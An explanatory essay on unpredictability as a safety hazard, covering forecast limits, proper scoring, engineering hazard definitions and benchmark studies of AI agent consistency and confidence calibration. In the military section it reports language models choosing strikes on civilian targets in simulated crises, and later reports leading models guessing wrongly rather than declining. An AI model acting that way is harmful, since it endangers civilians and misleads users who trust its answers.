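# Unpredictability as a safety hazard, and how to handle error margins in forecasts of society-wide interventions

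## What does it mean for a system to be predictable?

A system's predictability is how well a given observer, with given information, can forecast its behaviour over a given time ahead. The system can be a machine, a market, the weather, a computer program or a whole society. Safety engineers care about predictability because keeping a machine safe depends partly on knowing what it will do next. Governments depend on it when they plan society-wide interventions, which are deliberate measures that affect most of a population, such as lockdowns, interest-rate changes or limits on a technology. Much of the vocabulary comes from weather forecasters and statisticians, who have worked on the problem longest.

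### Predictable to whom, and how far ahead?

A commuter with a timetable can forecast the next train to the minute, while a visitor on the same platform without one knows only that trains seem to come now and then. The trains are equally regular for both, so the difference in how predictable they are comes from what each person knows.

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) defines forecastability as the amount of information a forecaster's present knowledge provides about a value some number of steps ahead. This amount is the most that any method can gain over always forecasting the long-run frequencies. Forecastability therefore depends on the forecaster's information as well as on the series of events.

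Predictability also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks, though looking further ahead is not always harder. A café owner who knows only last Saturday's takings can probably forecast next Saturday's better than Tuesday's, even though Tuesday comes first. *On the Limits of Prediction* (2026), a companion paper, makes the same point about real data, where useful information often clusters at seasonal intervals.

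Predictability also depends on the forecaster's skill and resources. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a fixed formula and a starting value, so anyone who knows both can predict every number, though the numbers look random to everyone else. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the unpredictability of an AI system relative to a set of forecasting methods and a resource budget, because some things look unpredictable until a new method reveals a pattern.

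### Chance and missing knowledge

Take a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A forecaster states a probability of heads, q, before each toss. Afterwards the forecaster takes the gap between q and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and squares it. Over many tosses the average squared error is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

If a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads, and it still has an expected squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who doesn't know about the bend and predicts 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25. A forecaster who is certain of heads on every toss does worst of the three, at 0.30.

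The two terms on the right correspond to two kinds of uncertainty. The 0.21 is chance (aleatory) uncertainty, which remains however much the forecaster learns about the coin's bias. The other term is knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty, which more data or a better model could reduce. A forecaster who watches ten tosses and uses the share of heads as the forecast will have an expected error of about 0.231. After a hundred tosses the expected error is about 0.212, and further tosses bring it closer to 0.21 but never below.

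That floor holds only for a forecaster who treats the coin as having a 70% chance of heads. With a high-speed camera and enough physics, one could measure the spin as the coin leaves the thumb and predict the toss better. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses a coin toss to argue that what looked like chance becomes a matter of knowledge once somebody knows the coin's full physical state. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) advise engineers to classify uncertainty as a lack of knowledge if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and as chance if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the boundary between the two "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

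Fundamental physics may be an exception. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), some of its randomness is part of the theory itself, and more precise measurement would not remove it. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that uncertainty is always personal, because people know different things, and that one kind of probability, a rational degree of belief, can describe both inherent randomness and missing knowledge. That seems right for assigning a probability, but the distinction still helps show whether spending money on more data would improve a forecast.

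### Why forecasts run out

A system can follow exact rules, with no chance involved, and still be impossible to forecast far ahead. Until the 19th century, according to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, physicists tacitly assumed that approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future. That assumption worked for planets, but *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed why it fails for many other systems. In it, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied a small set of equations for a fluid heated from below, whose solutions almost never repeat themselves. Two starting states that differ imperceptibly can end up far apart, so long-range forecasts fail even though the rules are fixed. This behaviour is called chaos.

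Growing errors produce a forecast horizon, the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess. Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of a quarter of a degree, the error doubles every three days, and the forecast becomes worthless when the error reaches eight degrees. That takes five doublings, or 15 days. If better instruments halve the starting error, the horizon moves back by one doubling, or three days. Extending it to 30 days would require a starting error 32 times smaller than the original.

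These figures are invented but not far off. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported that errors in the large atmospheric models of the time doubled every two to four days. Lorenz also found that better instruments eventually stop helping because errors in motions too small for a model to resolve reach full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors of about one degree in the larger weather patterns, even if observers measured those patterns perfectly, and these errors then keep doubling. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day weather forecasting has an absolute limit of a few weeks.

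The forecast horizon varies from day to day. Weisheimer (2023) explains in a lecture for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that errors grow faster from some starting states than from others, so some situations are predictable for longer.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit of a few weeks on weather forecasts, using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions step by step until GraphCast's forecast came as close as possible to the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days.

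The method requires data on how the weather actually turned out, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions when the forecast is made. Some of the gain also came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim ran a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same starting conditions, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

AI weather models may also be an unreliable guide to how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models lack the explosive early growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. The paper attributes this to training data that leave out the fast, small motions where the growth begins. It tested four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version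 gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version, whose training data were much finer in time, had error growth closer to that of the physics-based models and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

Less detail gave the better forecast. Mathematically, extra knowledge never hurts an ideal forecaster, but no real forecaster is ideal. The two teams still disagree about what the result means for the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim suspect that small errors only weakly disturb the large patterns, while Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarse data hide a real disturbance. Either way, forecasters today are limited to the shorter horizon because they don't have hindsight.

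### Error margins and honest scores

An error margin is a range around a forecast, stated with the probability that it contains the true value. For 1,000 tosses of the bent coin, the best forecast is 700 heads, with a 95% margin of about 672 to 728. The number of heads in a thousand tosses is therefore easy to predict, even though the result of a single toss is hard to predict.

Coverage is the share of past cases in which the true value fell inside the stated margin. If a forecaster has issued 200 margins at 95%, about 190 of them should contain the true value. If only 120 do, coverage is 60% and the margins are much too narrow. Calibration is the equivalent for probabilities. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should have rained on about 70 of them.

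Calibrated forecasts are more useful when their error margins are narrower. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation of 10,000 rounds of a simple forecasting game, in which one forecaster knew the current state of the system and another knew only its long-run record. Both passed the usual calibration test, but the informed forecaster's 95% margin works out at about 3.9 units wide and the other's at about 5.5.

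Forecasters also need a reason to report what they think. Suppose a manager pays forecasters of the bent coin more for a smaller gap between forecast and result, without squaring the gap. The honest forecast of 0.7 then has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30, so forecasters earn more by exaggerating. Squaring the gap makes 0.7 the best forecast. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the squared score for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In Brier's example, it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who cannot tell one day from another does best by forecasting 0.3 every day, which scores 0.42, while 0.2 every day scores 0.44. (Brier's 0.42 is twice the coin's 0.21 because Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain".) Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if only the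 forecaster's true belief earns the best expected score.

Error margins can also be scored in a way that rewards honesty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe a score that adds the width of the margin to a penalty for each miss, so lower scores are better. For a 95% margin, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the truth fell outside. A margin of 10 to 14 degrees scores 4 points if the temperature turns out to be 13, and 44 if it turns out to be 15. They tried three ways of setting 95% margins on a simulated series whose uncertainty changes from step to step, with 100,000 forecasts for each.

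| How the margin is set | Coverage | Average width | Average cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true uncertainty at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same margin at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest possible on average | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Coverage alone is not enough to distinguish the three recipes. The last recipe has the narrowest margins on average, but it achieves this by shrinking the margin to a single point at the steps where uncertainty is greatest. Because coverage is an average, a forecaster can have an excellent record and still fail when people most need a margin.

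### Hazards, branches and the two questions

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Ice on a doorstep is a hazard because someone could slip on it and break a wrist, even if it melts before anyone steps on it.

A system is unstable if a small disturbance makes it move further from its resting state. An unstable system can still be predictable. A car parked at the top of a hill with its handbrake off is unstable, but anybody can predict where it will go after a push. People often confuse instability with unpredictability, and the two do occur together in the weather, where Lorenz named instability as the immediate cause of the failure of long forecasts.

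A scenario branch is one of several distinct futures that a model allows. In the 1975 paper, Lorenz pointed to simple climate models with two steady states, one resembling an ice age and one a warm period like the present. Which state lasts forever in such a model may be a matter of chance, and nobody knew whether the real climate worked this way.

The first question is whether a system is dangerous simply because people can no longer predict it, especially when automated decision systems (software that makes or triggers decisions without a person approving each one) react to one another. The second is how people should state and use the uncertainty in a forecast of a society-wide intervention. This is hardest under ambiguity, where the evidence does not fix the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under ignorance, where nobody can list all the outcomes.

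People control a system by forecasting how it will respond to their actions. A driver brakes expecting the car to slow down, and a central bank raises interest rates expecting inflation to fall. Lorenz distinguished predicting what the climate will do next from predicting how it would change if, say, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Planning an intervention requires the second kind of prediction, and a forecaster with a good record on the first kind may not be able to make it.

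A large intervention can move a system away from the conditions in which its forecasts were tested. Lorenz warned about this in climate models that use the Earth's temperature to estimate how much sunlight it reflects. Scientists had fitted that rule to measurements from a warm period, and it might not hold in an ice age. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models do poorly on unprecedented extremes, and that simplified data-driven models with missing variables get the response to an outside push wrong. When a government closes every school in a country for the first time, its forecasters' past coverage comes only from periods when schools were open.

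## Can unpredictability be a hazard in itself?

Suppose a driver cannot tell whether a car's automatic steering will follow the next bend or drift out of the lane. Whether this is a hazard, even if the car stays in its lane, depends partly on what "hazard" means. Safety engineers define the word carefully because they begin by listing a system's hazards and then try to remove them.

### What engineers call a hazard

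The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a military standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event" that causes death, injury, illness or damage. The driver's situation seems to fit, because being unable to foresee what the steering will do is a condition that could lead to a crash if the driver grabs the wheel too late, or just as the car was about to steer correctly.

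But the standard has a separate term, causal factor, for whatever triggers a hazard. Its wording also allows an engineer to say that the hazard is the car leaving its lane and that the driver's uncertainty is a causal factor.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard more strictly, as a state of the whole system that designers want to prevent and that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. STPA is a method for working out how a system could cause losses, ideally before anyone builds it. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard because in the worst case they collide. Leveson and Thomas list "operator is distracted" as a common mistake in identifying hazards, because it describes one part of the system and is a possible cause of hazards. An operator who can't foresee the system's response likewise seems to be a possible cause of hazards, not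 a hazard.

Causes still matter a lot in this method. Leveson and Thomas treat safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a computer, chooses its actions based on an internal picture of the thing it controls. A pilot who believes the plane is descending when it is climbing may do something dangerous that would have been sensible in a descent. An operator who can't foresee how a machine will respond has a poor picture of it. Designers are therefore supposed to work out what each controller needs to know and make sure it gets that information.

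According to the Department of Defense standard, the goal should always be to eliminate a hazard if possible. Engineers should therefore try to eliminate unpredictability wherever they find it if it is a hazard, whereas if it is only a cause, they can leave it alone as long as something else, such as a barrier, prevents the harm.

### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues in detail that unpredictability is dangerous, using six imaginary self-driving cars. Each completes 62.5% of its journeys properly, but they fail in different conditions. One car's performance depends on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and two others' on both. No simple rule based on bends and fog predicts when the last two fail, and their failures may have no pattern at all.

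The six cars are equally good on average, but they differ in how well a passenger can predict their failures. If the first car does badly on winding roads, the passenger can look at a map and take the train when the route goes through the mountains. In either of the last two cars, every journey has a 37.5% chance of failure, and the passenger can't tell beforehand which journeys will fail.

The paper measures unpredictability with a formula:

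Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], where the minimum is over all forecasters p̂ in a set F.

Here i is the task (say, a journey), s is the AI system and u is the user. V is how well the task goes, p̂ gives the forecaster's probabilities for V, and v is the actual outcome. S is a strictly proper score, such as the squared error, and E averages it over many tasks. F contains every forecasting method that fits a given budget. Q is the lowest average error that any method in F achieves when they all forecast the same journeys.

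Suppose each journey either succeeds or fails. A forecaster who knows only the average will forecast a 62.5% chance of success before every journey and have an average squared error of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. If bends alone decide whether the first car succeeds, a forecaster with a map will have an error of zero. For the two cars that depend on both bends and fog, a forecaster who can use only one of the two will still do fairly badly, and one who can use both will do well.

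The paper also defines a "validity envelope", which is the largest set of conditions in which the system performs at least as well as required and the forecasts of its performance are accurate enough. For the first car, the envelope might be "straight roads in any weather". Operators could then restrict the car to those conditions. The last two cars may have no envelope, even though they perform just as well on average.

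All six cars fail equally often, so any difference in how much harm they do comes from whether people can predict the failures. The paper applies the same reasoning to human supervision. A driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions has to recognize them in time. Otherwise, the paper argues, supervision can make things worse.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 case that gives a sense of how much forecasting can help. Researchers had versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, clean up messy data. They trained a small separate program to estimate GPT-3's chance of success before each task, and rejected any task with an estimated chance below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, raising accuracy from 55.2% on all tasks to 69.2% on the remaining ones. The researchers rejected about 21 of every 100 tasks, and GPT-3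 would have gotten fewer than one of those right.

The other 54% of failures got through. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also rejected more correct answers.

### The military version

Military planners have a similar worry, with more at stake. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define an AI system's predictability as the degree to which one can answer "what will an AI system do?" Their "predictability problem" covers correct results as well as errors, because it concerns whether anyone could have foreseen the result when the system went into use. They argue that even a system with no design errors may produce results that are formally correct but unwanted.

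The law of war gives one reason why unpredictability can be a problem even when the result is correct. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the civilian harm that it "may be expected" to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will do can't apply the rule, however well the attack turns out. States also have to assess whether a new weapon is legal before they use it, and Drinkall notes that this is hard for systems whose behaviour varies with the context or changes with updates.

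I think this is the best argument for calling unpredictability a hazard, since here the safety rule consists of a forecast.

Drinkall's own experiment supports a narrower point, that language models' choices in a crisis can differ by model and become more harmful over time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The expected civilian deaths from the models' actions rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

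Drinkall calls this behaviour "concerning and unpredictable". The figures are concerning, but they describe tendencies that an officer could learn and forecast. One model hit civilian targets nearly four times as often as another, and this harm would be just as bad if everyone had predicted it. Drinkall proposes testing models before anyone uses them, which makes sense because tests can reveal such tendencies.

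In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because it can introduce randomness that nobody controls. The other problems Cummings cites, such as unreliable reasoning and a poor sense of space, would make a weapon dangerous even if it failed the same way every time.

### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

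When a beginner plays a strong chess program, anyone can predict the winner, even though hardly anyone can predict the program's moves. A beginner who could predict them could play as well as the program. The result is predictable because the program will find good moves, whatever they are.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* accepts this point. Nobody can predict everything a self-driving car will do on a journey, and passengers only need to know whether they will arrive safely. Even that is uncertain, since another driver may swerve into the car, but it is much easier to forecast than every touch of the brakes. People also want some AI systems to surprise them, for instance when they ask for an illustration or the wording of a wedding invitation.

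Forecasting the result without the moves requires knowing what the system is aiming at and how good it is. The chess forecast would fail if somebody had secretly set the program to lose. The unwanted but formally correct results that worry Taddeo and colleagues may be a milder form of the same problem, in which a system does well at something slightly different from what its operators intended. Being able to predict a win also doesn't make it any better for the person who loses.

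Unpredictability sometimes makes people safer. Suppose a tax office can check 100 of 1,000 firms each year. If it published the list in advance, the other 900 could cheat without risk. If it instead draws the 100 at random, every firm faces a 10% chance of a check. Suppose cheating saves a firm £5,000 and a firm caught cheating pays £80,000. The expected fine is then £8,000, which is more than the firm would save. A night watchman who varies patrol times protects a warehouse in the same way, because a burglar can't plan around the gaps.

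Randomness in inspections and patrols is useful only because other things are predictable. Firms won't be deterred unless they know roughly how likely a check is and how large the fine will be. A warehouse owner has to be able to count on the watchman turning up, even though burglars mustn't be able to forecast his patrol.

These cases also make it hard to list unpredictability as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas point out that "aircraft in flight" is a state that could lead to a loss but isn't a hazard, because preventing it would defeat the purpose of building aircraft. The unpredictability of a random audit isn't a hazard for the same reason.

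A system can be predictable and still unsafe. A car whose brakes never work is perfectly predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments and always picks a wrong one. Its accuracy is zero and its predictability is 100%. A company that knows this can switch the program off, but the program's choice rules out only one of the five departments for each complaint.

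The paper also considers a program that picks a department at random, and lists both its accuracy and its predictability as 20%. The predictability figure looks like a mistake. The paper defines predictability here as the chance that the best forecaster correctly anticipates whether the program will be right, and a forecaster who always said "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time. That forecaster would still be useless to the company, because giving the same forecast for every complaint doesn't separate the cases the program gets right from those it gets wrong.

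### Three programs and 125 scans

Suppose three programs read the same 1,000 X-ray scans. Program A misreads 100, all among 125 scans from one old machine. Program B also misreads 100, but at random. Program C misreads 20, also at random.

Now suppose the hospital has radiologists who can read 125 scans without making a mistake. With A, they should take the scans from the old machine, which removes every failure. With B, nobody knows which scans to pick, so any 125 scans will contain only about 12 of the failures.

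| Program | Where it fails | Failures if no radiologist is available | Failures if radiologists read 125 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only among 125 scans from one old machine | 100 | 0 |
| B | At random | 100 | About 88 |
| C | At random | 20 | About 18 |

In a remote clinic with no radiologist, C is by far the best choice. A's failures are easy to foresee, but that helps patients only if the clinic can send them elsewhere or scan them again on a better machine. In the hospital, A is the best choice, even though it fails five times as often as C on its own.

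Each scan the radiologists take over from the old machine prevents 0.8 failures on average, compared with 0.02 for each scan they take over from C. A does better than C only if they can read at least 103 of the 125 scans. The radiologists may also misread scans, particularly if the old machine produces blurry images. If they read all 125, A still does better as long as they misread no more than 17, or about 14%.

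*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* claims that a more predictable system is better if all else is equal. The comparison of A with B supports this wherever somebody can take over the marked cases. The paper also makes the stronger claim that predictability should come before performance, which is right for the hospital but wrong for the clinic.

The paper mentions a real example of this trade-off from a competition in which AI agents solved navigation tasks designed to test animal-like abilities. One entrant was more accurate than another but much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that someone who cares about both qualities might prefer the less accurate one. Whether they should depends on what they could do about a failure they predicted.

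Under the formula for Q with the squared error, programs A and C are, surprisingly, almost equally predictable. The best forecaster of A gives scans from the old machine an 80% chance of failure and the rest zero, for an average error of 0.02. The best forecaster of C gives every scan a 2% chance of failure, for an average error of 0.0196. B is less predictable. Its best forecaster gives every scan a 10% chance of failure, for an average error of 0.09.

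C's score is low because its failures are rare, but nobody can predict which scans they will affect. For a hospital deciding where to send its radiologists, a more useful measure is how much better a forecaster scores than someone who knows only the overall failure rate. The difference is 0.07 for A and zero for both B and C.

The marks can also go wrong. If a second machine starts producing scans that A can't read, the hospital will keep sending its radiologists to the first one, and nobody will check the new failures. A forecast that staff still trust after it has stopped working may be more dangerous than no forecast, because without one they would have chosen C.

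### When safety depends on a forecast

The hospital and the clinic use the same unpredictable programs but face different dangers. The same is true of physical machines. A factory robot whose arm moves unpredictably can't hurt anyone while it is locked behind a fence, but the same robot is dangerous to a worker who has to stand next to it and step out of the way in time.

Unpredictability is dangerous when safety relies on someone predicting what the system will do and acting in time. Under the Department of Defense definition, the worker's inability to foresee the arm's movements is a hazardous condition. Under Leveson and Thomas's definition, the hazard is a worker within reach of a moving arm, and unpredictability is one reason this hazard leads to an injury. Engineers would have to deal with the unpredictability under either definition.

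The fence depends on a forecast too, because whoever built it had to know how far the arm could reach and how hard it could hit. This is a good objection to the claim that unpredictability is not always a hazard. If nobody can predict even the limits of what a system might do, it is dangerous anywhere it has the power to cause harm, because no barrier can be trusted to hold it. But limits are usually much easier to forecast than behaviour, since the builder has to measure the arm only once, while a worker beside it needs a new forecast every second.

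A forecast's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 25 metres a second detects fog 200 metres ahead and correctly predicts that it won't be able to cope. The driver has eight seconds to take over. If the driver is reading and needs ten, the forecast comes too late. The same forecast, made from a weather report before the journey, would have let the driver take another route.

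The Department of Defense's categories for military software fit this argument. The top category covers software that controls potentially dangerous hardware when no planned, safe way to detect a problem and intervene is possible. It includes complex software with many interacting parts. The next category down covers software that leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. Below that is software whose commands someone or something else must complete, with several independent backups. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the worst possible accident to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. They don't rely on the probability of failure, as they would for hardware, because according to the department's standard, past data can't supply that probability for a single software function.

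The standard also ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective: removing it by choosing a different design, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding safety devices, adding warning devices, and using signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, it advises against relying on the last group alone. Unpredictability weakens warnings and training most, because they work only if people respond correctly and in time.

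An engineer can therefore either make an unpredictable system easier to forecast or redesign its surroundings so that nobody's safety depends on the forecast. Taddeo and colleagues recommend that governments regulate the whole team of people and machines, not only the AI system. That seems right, since the people determine which forecasts the team needs. Taddeo and colleagues also want operators to reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practical, and to accept less risk when the system's decisions have a greater impact.

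Redesigning the surroundings is harder if nobody has specified what the system should do. A report on AI from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation finds that current AI applications generally lack such a specification. This and their opaque decision-making make hazard analysis very difficult, and testing can only partly make up for the missing specification. In a nuclear plant, engineers might be unable to say how strong the fence has to be.

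The Department of Defense has a rule for a similar situation. If a programme hasn't completed the analysis and testing required for its most critical software, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high, even if the software has never failed. The programme's manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk.

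## Are AI systems becoming easier or harder to predict?

AI models now complete many tasks that earlier ones failed, so it is easier to forecast that a given attempt will succeed. That doesn't mean anyone can forecast which attempts will fail. Most of the evidence on predicting failures comes from tests of agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools such as a web browser or a booking system.

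### Five tries at every task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

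Every agent tried every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, gave the tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as date formats.

The simplest measure of consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If p is the share of its five attempts that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

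The Princeton University team publishes its scores on a dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The team's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an average outcome consistency of 0.60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agent attempted each question five times, so that average means it got between 42% and 63% of the questions right on some attempts and wrong on others. A user who got the right answer to one of those questions might have got a wrong one by asking again.

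A model can be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate model on GAIA got 12.9% of the answers right, but it has the same outcome consistency (0.84) as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which got 79.2% right. The weaker model is consistent mainly because it nearly always fails.

An early version of the paper mistakenly gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Four readers pointed this out, and the published figures use the formula above.

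The agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied a lot, especially on GAIA. This makes it harder for an auditor to reconstruct what an agent did and for a manager to budget for it.

The paper defines overall reliability as the average of three scores, for consistency, predictability and robustness to changed conditions. The team found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. On GAIA, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5% of the answers right and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76.2%, but reliability rose only from 0.78 to 0.82, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

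Whether a gain in reliability counts as small depends partly on the scale, since a score of 0.78 can't rise very far. Most models already recovered almost perfectly from failing tools, so that part of the score could hardly improve. But the newer Gemini gave half as many wrong answers as its predecessor while closing less than a fifth of the gap between its predecessor's reliability and a perfect score. Google's Flash models improved more, from 0.74 to 0.84.

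Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a more capable model has more ways of solving a problem, so it is less likely to use the same one twice.

As of late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. These results don't show whether the pattern continued in later models.

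### Can an agent's confidence warn of a failure?

After each attempt, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They define predictability as how well these ratings match the results. The agent itself therefore makes the forecast, and only after finishing the work. If an agent issues refunds, for example, a supervisor can use the ratings to decide which refunds to check, but a customer can't use them to decide beforehand whether to ask a person instead.

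An agent's confidence ratings can be calibrated, which means that they match how often it succeeds, and they can discriminate, which means that successes get higher ratings than failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't discriminate, so they don't help in choosing which results to check.

Calibration has improved clearly in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models do best. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it has not improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest models. Discrimination is usually measured by how often a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 57%, according to Princeton's page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

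The predictability score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between the rating and the result, so higher is better. As with the X-ray programs, a squared-error score looks good when failures are rare, so for comparison the last column of the table gives the score of a forecaster who knows only the agent's average success rate. The GPT-5.5 figures come from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

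| Model | Tasks | Success rate | Predictability score | Score for always forecasting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 82.1% | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
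| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 76.2% | 0.78 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.2's ratings were a worse forecast than giving the same figure of 60% every time. GPT-5.5's ratings matched the fixed forecast on τ-bench and did slightly better on GAIA. Both Gemini models' ratings did worse than the fixed forecast by about the same amount, so the newer model scored higher because it succeeded more often, not because its ratings were more informative. These comparisons are rough, particularly on τ-bench, where a single task makes up nearly 4% of the set.

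Mistakes in the tests can also make a model look unpredictable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently does the right thing looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a predictability score of 0.56 on the full set of τ-bench airline tasks, some of which contain errors, and 0.78 on the 26 tasks without errors.

A model can also warn its users by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, measures how often a model guesses on questions that it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

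Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gives about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of all its answers. The other guesses on 4% and gives one or two wrong answers, or under 3% of its answers. Both models give the same number of right answers, but only the second model's users can trust an answer without checking it.

The firm ran the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a range from 4% to 59% among leading models released in the same season suggests that guessing depends heavily on developers' choices. Guessing doesn't seem to disappear by itself as models get stronger.

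### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It calculates a score for every candidate and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the candidate with the highest score. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the agents' results still varied between attempts.

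Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits might have to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

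Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of additions for each word. Companies also process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with demand. Batch size can change the order of the additions, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times of day.

A tiny change in a language model's scores for possible next words usually makes no difference, because one word is far ahead. Occasionally two words are almost tied, and the change swaps their order. The model then calculates everything that follows from text that includes the new word, so the two answers can become increasingly different. Small differences also grow in Lorenz's weather equations, but in a language model they only start to grow when there is a near-tie.

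Longer answers have more chances to diverge. If, for illustration, each word had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being swapped, about 10% of 1,000-word answers would diverge somewhere. An agent that writes 20,000 words per task would diverge in 86% of tasks.

Engineers who control the computers could remove this variation by making them add the numbers in the same order every time, though this would probably slow the computers down. In Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's terms, the variation is knowledge uncertainty for those engineers and chance for a customer who rents the model over the internet.

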